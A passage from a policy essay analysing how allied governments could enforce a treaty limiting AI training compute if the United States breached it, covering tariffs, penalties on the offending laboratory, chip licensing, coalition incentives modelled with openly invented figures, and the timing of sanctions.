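The Anti-Coercion Instrument avoids the veto, but it would not cover a breach unless Washington also used trade or investment to demand a European decision. The EU might instead put the training limit into a trade agreement with its own dispute procedure. It could then enforce the limit with tariffs approved by qualified majority, as it does for its other trade agreements. The United States would have to accept this as part of the original bargain.

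The United States could also withdraw from the agreement. The Berkeley draft allows this on 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A president who had already defied inspectors would be unlikely to do either. But withdrawal would not excuse a breach committed before the withdrawal took effect, so the allies could continue their countermeasures while they sought a remedy.

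### One breach, five governments

Suppose the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea and Canada have ratified an agreement that limits AI training runs to 10^24 operations, provides for independent inspectors and gives the United States no veto. The inspectors report that an American company has trained a model with 3 × 10^24 operations. Under the Berkeley draft, a government that learns of such a run must report and halt it. If Washington did this and punished the company, its partners would have little reason to act. Suppose instead that the president calls the model vital to national security and refuses further inspections.

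The table shows goods trade in 2024, the last full year before the new American tariffs.

| Partner | US exports to it | Its exports to the US | Its exports to the US as a share of its GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $370 billion | $606 billion | 3% |
| Canada | $349 billion | $413 billion | 18% |
| Japan | $80 billion | $148 billion | 4% |
| UK | $80 billion | $68 billion | 2% |
| South Korea | $66 billion | $132 billion | 7% |

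Together, the five allies buy about 46% of US goods exports, so their tariffs could affect farmers and manufacturers in every state. But the allies would be more exposed than the United States, because their sales to America are worth more than 4% of their combined GDP, while American sales to them are worth about 3% of US GDP. The balance would be more favorable to the allies if they also restricted trade in services.

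The total doesn't show how much Canada differs from the other members. Canada is the most vulnerable, since a tariff war that is unpleasant for Britain could put Canada into recession. It is also one of the coalition's two most valuable members, because it buys more than a third of the American goods in the table.

A government should take part if:

p × V + C > K + R

Here p is the chance that the penalties restore compliance, V is the value of compliance to that country, C is any compensation from its partners, K is its loss from imposing the penalties, and R is its loss from American retaliation. For now, we assume that each government believes the penalties would collapse without it.

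The next table uses invented amounts in billions of dollars. If all five take part, the chance of success is 20%. It falls in proportion to the American exports the coalition no longer covers, to 12.6% without Canada and 7.8% with the EU alone. The last three columns give each government's net gain before compensation.

| | V | K | R | All five | Without Canada | EU alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
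| EU | 400 | 25 | 20 | +35 | +5 | −14 |
| Japan | 90 | 6 | 8 | +4 | −3 | |
| UK | 80 | 6 | 6 | +4 | −2 | |
| South Korea | 50 | 4 | 5 | +1 | −3 | |
| Canada | 60 | 10 | 15 | −13 | | |

Canada would lose $13 billion by joining, so without help it stays out. Japan, the UK and South Korea would gain from the full coalition, but Canada's absence lowers the chance of success enough that each would lose, so they leave too. The EU would still gain slightly if only Canada stayed out, but it would lose $14 billion acting alone, so it also gives up.

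If the EU paid Canada $14 billion at the start, Canada would gain $1 billion and the EU would keep $21 billion of its $35 billion. Everyone would then have a reason to participate. Once Canada had left, the EU could no longer afford to keep the others in, because Japan, the UK and South Korea would together need about $7 billion and the EU would have only $5 billion to spare. The allies would therefore have to agree on compensation before a crisis. The EU has not yet managed to fund such a scheme even among its own members.

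The assumption that every government thinks itself indispensable is optimistic. If South Korea expected the other four to go ahead anyway, it would count only how much its own participation raised the chance of success. It buys 7% of the exports in the table, so it would raise that chance by 1.4 percentage points. That increase is worth $0.7 billion to South Korea, but participating would cost it $9 billion. A rule that suspended all penalties when any member left would remove the temptation to let others pay, but Washington could then end the penalties by persuading just one government to leave.

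The result depends most on V, the value placed on compliance. If all five valued compliance ten times as highly, the EU would have reason to continue alone, and Canada would need no compensation. South Korea still would not join if it expected the others to act without it, because its contribution would be worth $7 billion and cost $9 billion. Scher and colleagues, who cite estimates of around a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction, would put the value of compliance far higher.

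Governments may also disagree about how much a particular breach matters. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so American officials could argue that a training run three times the limit had produced nothing dangerous. Allied leaders who wanted to avoid a confrontation would have an incentive to believe them.

### Adding China

China would bring its own market and, more importantly, its rare earths. Trump retreated in the 2025 tariff dispute after China restricted them. Suppose Chinese participation raised the chance of success to 30% but doubled American retaliation, because Washington saw its allies siding with a rival. The EU's net gain would rise from $35 billion to $55 billion. Canada would need $22 billion instead of $13 billion, which the EU could afford to pay. Japan would gain $5 billion, and South Korea would still gain $1 billion.

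On these figures the coalition should invite China, but politics makes that harder. The November accord among nine governments is meant to protect AI supplies from risks involving China. Japan and South Korea also depend on American protection, so the estimate that retaliation would double may be far too low for them.

China could also respond by resuming its own training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only around six months. American leaders would therefore take a threat to restart seriously. But carrying out the threat would end the agreement that the allies were trying to save. European governments might find that China, their partner in the sanctions, preferred a race to a settlement.

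China could be more useful as a separate party applying its own measures under the same treaty. Its measures would add to the allies' pressure without requiring Japan or Poland to coordinate sanctions with China.

### Penalties on the laboratory

A tariff on bourbon hurts people who had no part in the training run that broke the agreement. The allies could instead penalize the company responsible by fining it and restricting its access to their markets. The EU's AI Act already gives the Commission some of the necessary powers. Without needing a unanimous vote, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, restrict a model's sale in the EU, or order the model's withdrawal.

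Suppose the laboratory earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and expects the prohibited model to add $15 billion a year. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which the company could treat as a business expense. Losing the EU market would cost it $10 billion a year, still less than the model would add. If the five allies supplied 35% of its revenue and all closed their markets, the company would lose $17.5 billion a year, more than it would gain from the breach.

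This approach has a better chance of changing behaviour than general tariffs, because the penalty falls on the people who decide whether to train the model. It also avoids asking European companies to give up American customers, which is why the Blocking Statute failed. But the AI Act does not prohibit a training run in Texas. The EU would have to write the treaty limit into its own law in advance, and make compliance a condition for selling any of the company's models in Europe. Otherwise the company could use the prohibited model for its own research and keep selling its older ones. Barnett considers this private use especially dangerous, because a model that can automate AI research might soon produce a much stronger successor.

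The ban would also hurt European customers. Hospitals and companies that had built their work around the banned models would need time to change supplier, while their American competitors could keep using the models. A transition period of several months would make the ban easier to sustain, but it would also give the laboratory time to seek help from the US government.

Washington would very likely give that help, as it did after earlier European fines on technology companies. If it now threatened tariffs to make the Commission drop a fine or reopen the market, the Anti-Coercion Instrument would cover that threat. A measure against one company could therefore give the EU a legal basis for wider penalties, which the original breach did not provide.

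### Penalties agreed in advance

The middle-power proposal is meant to prevent defection by fixing the response before anyone knows who the offender will be. The EU would hold its unanimous vote at ratification, when no American president was threatening anyone. A standing law could impose a 10% duty 14 days after inspectors find a violation and raise it each month, much as the EU did in the dispute over export tax breaks. Stopping the increases would require a new decision, so a hesitant government would have to ask its partners publicly for leniency.

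Automatic penalties make the inspectors' findings more important. Two teams might count the operations in a long training run differently, and a company could divide one run into several that each stayed below the limit. A small panel should therefore be able to review a finding within a fixed period, perhaps ten days, without a political vote. The allies could also repeal the law once it began to hurt. Committing in advance helps somewhat by making retreat slower and more visible, but it cannot prevent it.

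Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of their draft. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each side permanently disable the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Countries could also place important data centres in third states, which could confiscate them after a breach. Any of these would hurt the offender within hours, without relying on a bank, an exporter or an EU vote. For the same reason, the United States would be reluctant to accept them. A licensing system that can stop a prohibited training run could also shut down hospitals' software by mistake or during an unrelated dispute.

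Holding some of the licences would give allies a power over the United States that none of their existing measures provides. They would be most likely to gain it if the United States wanted the same power over China and had to accept a shared system to get it.

Withholding supplies falls between these devices and ordinary sanctions, and for most supplies it would take effect slowly. The agreement could strengthen the allies' position by requiring a current inspection certificate for every new shipment of chips or memory. If inspections stopped, suppliers would be following the agreed terms when they held back deliveries. This would limit the laboratory's expansion but leave it with the chips it already had.

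### Congress, courts and investors

American institutions could sometimes enforce the agreement when allies could not, depending largely on how the United States joined. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation is not automatically enforceable in American courts. Congress would need to pass a law that prohibits oversized training runs and sets penalties. A later president could not repeal that law alone, but could decline to prosecute violations, and courts rarely order the government to bring a case. Congress could reduce this risk by letting whistleblowers or state governments sue, though judges might dismiss their suits for lack of a concrete injury.

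The allies' tariffs would be most useful if they gave American exporters a reason to lobby for compliance, as in the meat-labelling dispute. Rival laboratories that had obeyed the limit and resented a competitor's advantage might join the exporters. The laboratory that broke the limit would oppose them, as would its suppliers and investors, since all of them might profit from the breach.

The coalition could not count on investors to oppose a breach. Shareholders could sue a listed company that had told them it was complying with the treaty, and a fall in the market might alarm the president, as it probably did over Greenland. But news of a much stronger model could just as easily raise the company's share price. Market pressure would be more reliable if the breach exposed the company to large, certain losses abroad, so measures against the laboratory and pressure inside the United States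 would strengthen each other.

### The price of American protection

The sums in the table exclude the loss of American troops or weapons. Suppose South Korea values the American military presence at $500 billion and thinks joining the penalties creates a 2% chance of losing it. The expected loss is $10 billion, which turns its $1 billion gain into a net loss of $9 billion.

The EU's unanimity rule makes this worse, because the most frightened member can block action by all the others. A Baltic government that regards American forces as its best protection against Russia might block an asset freeze, even if it shared the other allies' concern about AI. This is a strong argument for using tariffs and market rules, which do not require every government's consent.

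If allied leaders believed that the prohibited model threatened their survival, however, their reliance on American protection would no longer be enough to deter them from penalizing the United States, because the United States would itself be creating the danger. Governments have not behaved as though they believe this. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5, they asked for more access to American AI.

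### Hours to train, months to punish

Time may be the allies' most serious problem. The Nvidia H100 chip, which the draft uses as its unit of measurement, performs 989 trillion operations a second at full speed. A data centre with 100,000 of them, working at an assumed 40% of that rate, would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours and finish the run in the scenario in less than a day. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that the draft leaves unmonitored, would need five years to reach the limit.

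By contrast, President Bush's steel tariffs lasted more than 20 months, although the allies won that dispute. A government can reverse a tariff at any time, and exporters can recover. But Barnett points out that training a model leaves many copies on many machines, and that no known method lets one government prove to another that it has deleted them all.

Penalties imposed after a breach therefore could not restore the earlier situation, but they might persuade Washington to accept inspectors at the laboratory, keep the model off other computers and stop the next run. These aims are worth pursuing, but V should include only the danger that can still be prevented. If the model could already automate AI research, V could be much lower than the value of preventing the original run.

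The limit would also become less effective during a long dispute. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that took 10^24 operations at the time of the breach would take about 3 × 10^23 a year later at the slower rate. At the faster rate, it would take less than 2 × 10^22, which is not far above the level at which the draft starts to require approval. Restrictions on research could slow this, but a government that had expelled the inspectors would probably ignore those too.

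Most of the deterrent must therefore come from penalties that a laboratory can predict before it starts training a model. Examples would be a rule that closes five markets to the company on the day inspectors lose access, or chips that need a current licence to run. The laboratory could not predict a tariff that 27 governments begin to discuss only after the model exists.
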